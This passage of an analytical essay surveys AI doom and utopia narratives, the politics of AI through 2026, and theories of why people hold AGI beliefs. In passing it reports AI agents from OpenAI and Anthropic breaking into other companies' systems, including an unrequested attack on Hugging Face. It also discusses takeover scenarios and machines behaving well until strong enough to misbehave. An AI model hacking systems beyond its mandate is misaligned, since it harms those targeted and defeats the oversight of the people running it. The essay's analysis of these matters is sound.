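In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) writes that the suspect had previously said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race, and had written a manifesto listing AI leaders to kill. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a group linked to six deaths, whose leader came out of the rationalist community and drifted towards violence, but adds that the leader is not representative of rationalists.

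Abrams argues that people who think the world is about to end will tolerate more risk and feel released from ordinary ethical rules. The Islamic State and white supremacist groups have used apocalyptic visions in this way. Abrams thinks the heads of AI companies may encourage the few listeners who are prepared to kill when they use similar language. Abrams wants companies to be open about the dangers but avoid "doomerism".

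The suspect's reported beliefs make it plausible that fear of extinction influenced the choice of target, but it is much harder to show that calmer language would have prevented the attack. Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone, so apocalyptic belief is a very poor predictor of violence. Some of Abrams's examples of dangerous rhetoric are also mild. Altman told the Senate that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", which is also true of ordinary engineering projects such as bridges.

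People who warn of extinction also reply that they believe what they are saying. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone cannot honestly say so without frightening anyone. The researcher can, however, avoid calling particular executives murderers, say that violence is wrong, and point out that it would not work, since a company that lost its chief executive would appoint another. PauseAI requires its members to be non-violent. Critics can still question whether every speaker is this careful, but that is a narrower complaint than objecting to apocalyptic language in general.

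Researchers could check whether threats against AI companies rise after warnings receive heavy coverage. They would have to account for layoffs and data-centre disputes, which also make people angry. Records of threats would probably be more informative than records of attacks, because attacks are so rare.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held a series of AI summits since 2023, and their joint statements record how the official view of catastrophe changed.

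| Summit | Signatories | What the joint text says about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement | Governments should identify when a model poses severe risks, including by evading human oversight |
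| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | No comparable warning; the text concentrates on access, jobs, energy and trustworthy AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No comparable warning; the text stresses access and growth, and favours voluntary safety measures by industry |

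The extinction narrative plausibly caused the wording of the Bletchley declaration. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, a few days before they signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and announced the summit in June. The declaration also uses the vocabulary of AI safety researchers when it refers to "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Concern about jobs alone would not explain that phrase, and the invitation to China makes it unlikely that China was the main worry.

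By the Paris summit, politics had changed more than the evidence on AI risk had. Donald Trump had returned to office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, which made the race look tighter. France was using the summit to attract investment in data centres. US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". An international scientific report commissioned at Bletchley and published less than two weeks before the summit still treated loss of control as a possibility on which experts disagreed.

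Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration, but its government complained that it gave too little attention to national security and lacked practical detail on global governance. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name suited a focus on crime and hostile states more than a focus on runaway AI, but the institute continued to test the most capable models.

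The hosts' priorities explain most of the New Delhi declaration. India wanted poorer countries to have access to computing power and useful applications. The American delegation told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI, but it could sign a declaration based on voluntary measures. The British and American testing institutes and the scientific report have outlasted the language used when they were created. Closing an institute is harder than dropping a warning from a communiqué because it means dismissing staff.

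British politicians returned to the subject in late 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for urgent regulation after an AI-enabled cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, ETV Bharat reports. Such an attack is reason enough for a prime minister to want new rules, regardless of their views on extinction.

### "Super Intelligence" at the White House

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). A week later, at the United Nations, Trump proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

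Trump made the term "Super Intelligence" official on 29 September with an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, reports, websites and other documents that are not laws. The text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, says the new term reflects the "limitless opportunities" the technology creates. This wording brings the utopian narrative into an official document, although the order makes no predictions. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order defines super intelligence as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that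 people set, so the new term also applies to spam filters.

Trump's rebranding of AI as "Super Intelligence" has had a modest practical effect. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that officials mostly comply, but that both terms appear on the websites of major departments. One State Department page calls a project the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". In December, Trump said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it.

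The order could have larger consequences if Congress adopts its definition. The president's science adviser had 60 days to turn that definition into a legislative proposal. Campaigners who want to ban superintelligence mean machines that do not yet exist, but under Trump's definition their ban would cover every chatbot and spam filter in the country, which would make it easy to ridicule. There is no sign that Trump intended this. Hindustan Times reports that the White House wanted to improve the technology's image during a backlash over electricity prices and jobs.

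#### The accord

Earlier the same day, Trump and six executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its single page asks each company for four layers of oversight, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The controls should also stop models from hacking into systems unintentionally.
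2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board reads the reports.

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the White House but did not sign. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding". It has no legal force, although it says its measures might eventually become laws or regulations.

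Recent incidents explain much of the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and a government that cared only about cybersecurity would want that to stop. The extinction narrative probably explains some of the details. The safety community had the idea of monitoring "alignment" long before it became a corporate duty, and Amodei had proposed outside evaluators 17 days earlier. The accord does not limit the speed of development, and rivalry with China is the better explanation for that omission. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* notes that the administration presents AI as a strategic competition, and that Trump said that morning that the country should not "stifle" it.

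Amodei called the accord "a start", Basu reports, while David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump.

#### Hostility to effective altruism

Basu's description of Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman" follows earlier attacks on Anthropic. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of using fear to get regulations that would suit it. In February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attacked it for what he called the sanctimonious rhetoric of "effective altruism". They were in dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Neither issue has much to do with extinction, so "effective altruism" had become a general term of abuse for people who wanted limits on AI.

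The attacks have some basis in fact. Donors connected to effective altruism paid for much of the field, and officials may fairly ask who funds the advice they get. But the funding has no bearing on whether an autonomous weapon is reliable. Despite the hostility, Amodei signed an accord at the White House that contains part of what he had asked for.

### Congress, campaign money and the midterms

On 15 September the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, organised by the Future of Life Institute. WKAR reports that nearly 300 people attended, among them religious leaders, actors, and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

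Sanders warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and escape control, and promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon said "We're not doomers" and called for the United States to remove all Chinese nationals from its laboratories and to stop sharing chips and knowledge with China. The two men distrust the same executives, but Bannon's policy would make Sanders's treaty harder to negotiate. A coalition like this may be able to block a law that favours the industry, because its members only have to agree on what they oppose.

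Sanders's reasons seem to have widened over time. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* reports that in December 2025 his main arguments were about lost jobs and the power of billionaires. Coxon's resignation does not fully explain the change, because Sanders had already discussed AI's dangers in public with Geoffrey Hinton in November 2025. Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" on frontier AI shows insiders' influence more clearly. His first reason, quoted by Common Dreams, was that "the people building this technology are concerned about the loss of human control". He also blamed corruption, saying that investors had paid for Trump's return to office in exchange for a free hand on AI.

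House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. At the same time, the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. One way to sort such measures is by whether a politician who had never heard of the extinction narrative would still have wanted them.

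| Measure or position | Would it make sense without fear of losing control of AI? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence | Hardly | Fear of losing control, with distrust of billionaires |
| White House accord | Partly | Hacking incidents and insiders' warnings |
| Order to say "Super Intelligence" | Yes | Backlash over energy costs and jobs |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Yes | Electricity bills |
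| Johnson's refusal of a moratorium | Yes | Rivalry with China |
| New York's moratorium in schools | Yes | Concern for children |

The test is crude because politicians can have several motives and may give the most popular one. Fear of extinction could also have helped the ratepayers' bill by making AI companies less popular. But most of the measures that had advanced furthest by the autumn did not depend on that fear.

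Campaign money came from both sides of the industry. The LessWrong post reports that a political action committee aligned with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had $125 million, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action. Companies with a commercial interest in the rules were therefore paying for much of the debate over them, including the case for stricter rules.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. These resemble the themes that did best in the message tests. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though the industry's campaign groups did badly and the pro-safety groups did well. Candidates backed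 by pro-safety groups may have won because voters disliked the president, so the groups' record is weak evidence that voters shared their fears.

After the election Sanders went further, declaring AI a "national emergency" in early December, according to Giella. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that the new Congress would not call AI "SI" unless it meant a frontier model at or near actual superintelligence. In this respect, Lieu uses the term the same way as people who fear superintelligence.

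### How China and India describe AGI

American politicians who oppose a slowdown often say that China is racing to AGI. Chinese official documents give this claim only limited support. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, told officials to take the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously and to guard against its risks. English reports often translate the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that does many tasks.

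China's main AI plan, "AI Plus", was released in August 2025 and focuses on the use of AI. It aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This focus suggests that the government may not expect a superintelligence to settle the contest between nations, since it might then care less about the spread of smart devices. But public plans may not reveal everything, and some Chinese companies do want AGI, including DeepSeek, whose founder has described it as the company's goal.

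Chinese officials also talk about losing control of AI. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that AI should always remain under human control. A 2024 safety framework from a national standards committee went further, listing the possibility of AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself and trying to seize power from people. At Davos in January 2025, the vice premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car that nobody can drive fast with confidence unless the brakes work.

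That language resembles the Western extinction narrative, and Chinese scientists who have signed international statements on AI risk may have helped bring it into official texts. But most of China's binding rules are meant to keep AI under the control of the Communist Party, which is a different aim from keeping it under human control. Companies must register public chatbots with the state, and the chatbots' answers must reflect "core socialist values". Diplomacy is also part of the explanation, because when China calls for global cooperation on AI, it invites other countries to object to American restrictions on chips.

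India's government has mostly chosen a practical version of the hopeful story. At the New Delhi summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that some people see fear in AI, but India sees fortune and the future. The country's November 2025 governance guidelines list loss of control among the risks, but they also adopt "innovation over restraint" as a principle and rely mainly on existing laws.

India's position in the industry could explain that choice without any belief about superintelligence. Cheap access to models that others have trained could raise farm yields and bring medical advice to villages without a doctor. Indian companies mostly build on such models, so a national limit on frontier training would do India little harm, but it would also do almost nothing to reduce the danger of extinction. An Indian minister who took that danger seriously would therefore have to persuade the American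 and Chinese governments, and in February 2026 the American delegation said in New Delhi that it did not want global governance.

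## Competing explanations of why people hold these beliefs

An Indian minister can support AI for the sake of farm yields without having any opinion about superintelligence, but many of the researchers, donors and executives who made AGI a political subject hold more sweeping beliefs about it. Scholars and journalists have proposed five main explanations for these beliefs: inherited religious patterns, ideology, money and power, a habit of mind like that of conspiracy theorists, and a response to evidence. Several may apply to the same person. A researcher might get the idea from a book with a religious plot, keep it because a foundation pays for the work, and hold it more firmly after trying a new model. The explanations differ on who should hold the beliefs, when they should start and what should make them stop, so historical evidence can help test them.

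### A heaven run on computers

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found the same three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypses and in popular books about robots. Believers feel alienated from the world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies to live in. For Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, the trouble with the world is the human body, which learns slowly, forgets and dies. The new world is virtual, and people enter it by copying their minds into machines. Both men expected computers to simulate the dead well enough to bring them back. In their accounts, evolution replaces God's plan and is just as certain to succeed.

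Some of the best evidence comes from believers' own words. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, notes that Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. Most of these writers reject God, but they could still absorb the apocalyptic pattern from the culture around them. Popular science and science fiction then spread it to people who don't read the Book of Revelation. Rolling Stone profiled Kurzweil in 2009, and the Tribeca Film Festival picked a documentary about him as one of 24 films from more than 2,200 submissions.

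If Geraci is right, people's religious surroundings should affect what they expect from AI, even if they know the same facts about computers. He offers Japan as a comparison. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood, though he also said nobody could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. A robot could therefore have a place in religion without bringing history to an end. Geraci later compared India with the United States in a book. *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an excerpt published in ThePrint, also traces some American anxieties to the conflict with the Soviet Union.

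Other cases fit Geraci's explanation less well. More than a quarter of South Koreans are Christian, yet Pew found South Koreans much less worried than Americans about everyday AI. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese head of the investment company SoftBank, told shareholders in 2024 that his purpose in life was to bring about artificial superintelligence. A Chinese standards committee has listed machines seizing power among the risks of AI. Geraci could answer that the ideas travelled from America in books and films. That is plausible, but it would mean that people can accept these ideas without a Christian upbringing.

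The theory also fits the utopian narrative much better than the extinction one. In MIRI's account, nobody is saved, not even the believers, and no paradise follows. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, tries to cover both narratives with a six-step pattern: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Superintelligence is the Antichrist, and the researcher who aligns it is the saviour. Thelot also counts scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second as a rescue, so the pattern is loose enough to fit a warning about a real asteroid. Fitting the pattern therefore doesn't show that a warning is false.

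Thelot nevertheless concludes from the resemblance that the warnings matter less for policy. Geraci is usually more careful. He wrote in 2010 that such promises shape public debate "whether or not they are plausible". His 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies* went further, arguing that the parallels call the predictions into question because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. But it conceded that progress in computing is measurable, which gives Kurzweil more evidence than a prophet who relies on a dream.

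Believers have noticed the resemblance to religion too. Dario Amodei disliked AI leaders who talk like prophets, and Barkett shows that he also meant to avoid "uploaded minds, space exploration, or general cyberpunk vibes". He left out the ideas most like the heaven Geraci describes, but kept the doubled lifespan.

### The TESCREAL bundle

A different objection to Geraci came from Ali, in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*. As Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise it, his analysis misses the history and politics of race and colonialism. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put that history at the centre of their own explanation. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

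- transhumanism, which wants to enhance people with technology
- Extropianism and cosmism, which both look forward to posthuman minds spreading through space
- singularitarianism, the belief that superhuman intelligence is coming fairly soon
- rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* traces the values behind much of the drive to build AGI to the twentieth-century British and American eugenics movement. It argues that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, which they can test for safety, instead of a machine that supposedly knows everything.

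Some evidence supports part of this. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, also led Britain's Eugenics Society. Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, although he thought genetic engineering would arrive before these pressures mattered. In 1996, he had written to the Extropians' email list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur in the same email. He apologised in 2023.

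The bundle also helps explain some conclusions that would otherwise seem bizarre. Torres points out in the Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* that an existential risk, in Bostrom's sense, is anything that stops humanity from reaching its long-term potential, which might include trillions of digital people. By that standard, a nuclear war with survivors is much less bad than an AGI that kills everyone. Neither a salary nor fear for his own life would explain Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer when someone asked him how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He said that enough should survive to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

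Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman or to colonise space. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders find strange, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech.

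Brennan also argues that the dispute is mostly about facts. Toby Ord gives climate change a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, and someone who cared enough about the distant future might consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes for that reason alone. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think AI is more dangerous. Their values give them a reason to prevent extinction, but singling out AI requires a separate belief about machines.

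Torres's own history supports Brennan here. Torres, a former longtermist, had turned against the philosophy by 2021 but wrote in 2023 of having found the case for AI extinction "somewhat convincing" until fairly recently. Torres therefore gave up the values before the factual belief. In the same article, Torres says that people should care about literal extinction, but rejects the danger from AGI because nobody has plausibly explained how it would kill everyone.

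The argument from eugenics has another weakness, and *Against TESCREALISM* compares it to calling someone a eugenicist because a great-great-grandfather was one. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two founders of statistics, were leading eugenicists, yet present-harm critics rightly use correlations to expose biased software. Gebru and Torres can reply that the attitudes behind eugenics persist today, which would matter a great deal. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare the attitudes of people working on AGI with those of other software engineers, because prejudice in the technology industry is not confined to AGI laboratories.

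If ideology were the main cause, alarm about AGI should be rare among people outside the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies. Ideology explains why a few hundred people took the subject seriously in 2005, but not why Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders do now. Torres calls it unfortunate that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have joined the pessimists. Their alarm is also hard for the theory to explain, since neither came to it through longtermism.

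### Money and power

People often believe what benefits them. Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, says that those who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. On this view, even sincere pessimists feed the enthusiasm they want to stop. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that people who voice existential fears have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Belsunces Gonçalves points to power, arguing that stories of extinction justify leaving control of AGI to a few people.

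The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic supports the AI Now Institute's point about consequences. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a warning can enrich a company even if nobody gave it for that purpose.

Money doesn't explain the early history of these beliefs, because I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Yudkowsky held them before there was much money in them. If money caused the beliefs, people should also drop them when they stand to lose money by holding them, but Jacob Coxon left before he owned any Anthropic shares, and Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, though at 75 he was giving up less than a younger scientist would have.

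These cases rule out greed as the whole explanation. They can't show how common a motive greed is, since reporters write about the person who resigns and seldom about the hundreds who stay. Leaving also has rewards, such as a large audience or a job with a group that admires the sacrifice.

Funding explains who gets heard much better than it explains why people hold their beliefs. A foundation that pays people worried about AGI to write full-time will increase the number of books about its dangers, even if it never changes anyone's mind. A company that hires enthusiasts will similarly increase the amount of enthusiastic writing. Both select people who already hold a view, much as student groups attract people who are already concerned.

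A financial stake also predicts belief in AI's importance better than belief in doom. Andreessen invests in AI, Jensen Huang sells the chips and Amodei runs a laboratory. All three profit if customers think AI will transform the world, but only Amodei talks much about catastrophe. Researchers could use the planned sale of Anthropic's shares as a rough test of whether self-interest shapes beliefs, by surveying employees anonymously before they can sell and again after some have sold. If it does, those who sold should change their estimates more than those who kept their shares.

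### A theory that nobody can debunk

*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), an essay for MIT Technology Review, draws on the religious and commercial explanations and adds that belief in AGI works like a conspiracy theory. AGI has no precise definition, so nobody can show that it isn't coming, and when a predicted date passes, believers choose another. They also feel they have grasped a hidden truth. Heaven thinks the belief diverts enormous sums and a lot of talent from tangible problems.

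The comparison to a conspiracy theory works better as a description of how belief in AGI survives bad news than as a description of the plan to build it. Conspiracy theories about the moon landings require hidden plotters, but companies announce their AGI plans in press releases, and OpenAI has published its intention to build AGI since 2018.

Andreessen makes a related complaint, but only about extinction. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), he argues that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, and that the extinction claim has none. He also argues that the claim contradicts itself, because the AI would have to be able to destroy the world but stupid enough to be derailed by a bug or by following a rule blindly.

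A system can understand exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue something else, as the paper-clip example was meant to show, so the contradiction is only apparent. Bostrom's argument requires domination only as a means to other goals, so it is unaffected by Grba's related objection that software built for a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose.

The complaint about testing is harder to answer. Torres is not convinced by the published scenarios, which include swarms of mosquito-like robots and airborne bacteria that kill everyone at the same moment. Some pessimists reply that a superintelligence would have technology that looks like magic to us. Torres answers that if magic is allowed, anything could happen, including our survival, so there is nothing left to discuss.

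A better reply is that a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. The strength of this reply depends on how closely the world resembles chess. A grandmaster needs only the board, but an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to run experiments, obtain materials and probably get help from people, and even a brilliant planner might fail at any of these. People who think intelligence can overcome such obstacles will find the missing details unimportant, while those who don't will consider them most of the argument.

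If Heaven is right, believers should postpone their predicted dates only when they have to, never bring them forward, and never change their minds about anything fundamental. Some have behaved like this, but many haven't. Yudkowsky stopped believing that a superintelligence would automatically be good. Torres left altogether. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down and named the developments that persuaded him. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI programme moved the expected date earlier.

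Heaven's criticism is strongest against the claim that nobody would survive the first serious failure. Years of good behaviour by weaker machines will not reassure people who make this claim, because they think a machine might behave well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. They may be right, but they can't cite experience as confirmation.

### Forecasts and what happened

The last explanation is that people came to believe in AGI because they saw machines do things they had thought machines couldn't do. If so, opinions should change soon after big advances, starting with people who understand the technology, and the change shouldn't depend on income, religion or politics.

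Several senior scientists changed their minds in this way in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. Hinton said he no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio cut his estimate from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had mocked Kurzweil's forecasts for years, said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. None of the three depended on grants from effective altruists, but Hinton and Bengio are old colleagues, so their testimony is not entirely independent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, looked at the same systems and dismissed the fear of a takeover as ridiculous. LeCun worked for Meta at the time, but Hinton had also been working for a large technology company, Google.

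This explanation fits the public less well. The jump in Americans' concern between 2022 and 2023 could be a response to ChatGPT or to the heavy news coverage of it. But the national figure then hardly changed while AI improved greatly, and concern among Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions although both had access to the same chatbots.

Whether believers were responding to evidence also depends on how good their forecasts were. The table includes two sceptical forecasts from 2022. One is Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The other comes from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament that asked superforecasters and AI experts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

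| Made in | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before 2000 | Wrong |
| 1993 | Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
| About 2001 | Singularity Institute: its own AI would overtake people by 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2011 | Shane Legg: 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | Still open |
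| 2021 | Kokotajlo: a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026 | Very accurate on the technology, mostly wrong on its social effects |
| 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | Wrong about how far it would get |
| 2022 | Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025; AI experts: 8.6% | Two companies' models reached the gold standard in July 2025 |

For decades believers expected advances in AI much too soon, but in recent years sceptics have mostly underestimated how fast it would progress. Even people who worried about AI underestimated it. In 2021 Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. Marcus can fairly point out that today's best systems combine neural networks with running code and proof checkers, which is close to what he recommended.

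Progress since then has been faster still. METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software problems with checkable answers, so they are easier to score than most jobs. In mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis was only the most famous success. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong analysis by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025.

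These results refute the claim that talk of AGI is detached from any real technology. Geraci wrote in 2018 that Moravec's vision looked little closer than it had in the 1980s, and joked about Kurzweil's team at Google, which was working on suggested email replies. That judgement is now badly out of date for machine intelligence, though it still holds for copying minds into computers.

The same results are very weak evidence about whether extinction or utopia will follow. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both expected machines to become extremely capable, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't settle which of them is right. It doesn't show whether developers can choose a system's goals, on which the extinction argument depends. Nor does it show that AI can end ageing. A computer can check a proof in hours, but testing whether a drug adds 50 years to people's lives takes decades. The attack by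 OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is more relevant to control, because nobody had asked for it, though it fell far short of a takeover.

Forecasts about society have done worse than forecasts about machines. Moravec expected that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that companies would soon stop making it. Investors valued OpenAI more highly a few months after the Hugging Face attack than they had before it.

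Researchers could use this progress to test how much people's beliefs depend on evidence. In Field's survey, published in early 2025, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19% agreed with both. Anyone who was calm only because AGI seemed remote ought to be less calm now. If Field surveyed these people again and they gave a different reason for not worrying, that would suggest that distance had never been their real reason. The same test would work on believers whose predicted dates have passed.

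### Earlier technological apocalypses

Sceptics often point out that people have predicted the end of civilisation before. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* finds that such fears about technology first became popular surprisingly late, after the First World War. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public hardly noticed. After the war, writers widely predicted that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), poison gas kills everyone in Europe. Later generations feared nuclear war, pollution and exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming. Civilisation has survived, and the article concludes that people want more such apocalypses than actually occur.

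That is a good reason to treat widespread alarm as weak evidence of danger, since people seem to become frightened of technology more readily than the outcomes justify. But Palladium itself says that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs to be judged separately. The past failures also reveal little about AI, for several reasons.

Some of the alarms were at least partly justified. People who expected bombers to destroy cities in the next war were right about the bombing but overestimated its effect on the outcome. Nuclear war and global warming are still dangers, so it is too early to count warnings about them as failed predictions. A warning can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. After chemists warned that certain refrigerants and spray-can gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is recovering.

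The predictions also failed for different reasons. Plant breeders helped prevent the predicted mass starvation from overpopulation by developing better wheat and rice, which has no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 failed dates for the end of the world, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Those failures are strong evidence against working out the date from scripture. The failed predictions by Good and the Singularity Institute are more relevant to AI, and they are evidence against confident dates.

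How much a series of failed predictions of disaster should matter depends on how confident the forecasters were. For simplicity, this example assumes that the five big fears since 1918 (industrial war, nuclear war, pollution and exhausted resources, overpopulation, and warming) are independent and have all passed. If each carried a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of escaping all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

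| Chance of disaster from each danger | Chance of escaping all five |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.001% |

If each danger had been a real 10% risk, we would probably still have escaped all five. Someone who began by thinking "10% each" and "no danger at all" equally likely should now give the first about 37%, a fairly small change. Someone who had predicted disaster with 90% confidence each time would have almost no credibility left. By this reasoning, past false alarms count more against the estimate from MIRI's researchers, who put the risk above 90% if governments do not act, than against Hinton's. Even so, MIRI's researchers did not make the earlier predictions and can fairly ask to be judged on their own argument.

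Counting failed predictions is also less informative about extinction than about other catastrophes. Survivors could have recorded a famine that killed half of humanity, so the failure of such predictions is evidence. Nobody could record human extinction, so any list of past extinction alarms will contain none that came true, however large the risks were. Near misses are better evidence, but a list of failed predictions would treat them like uneventful days. In September 1983 a Soviet computer system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false.
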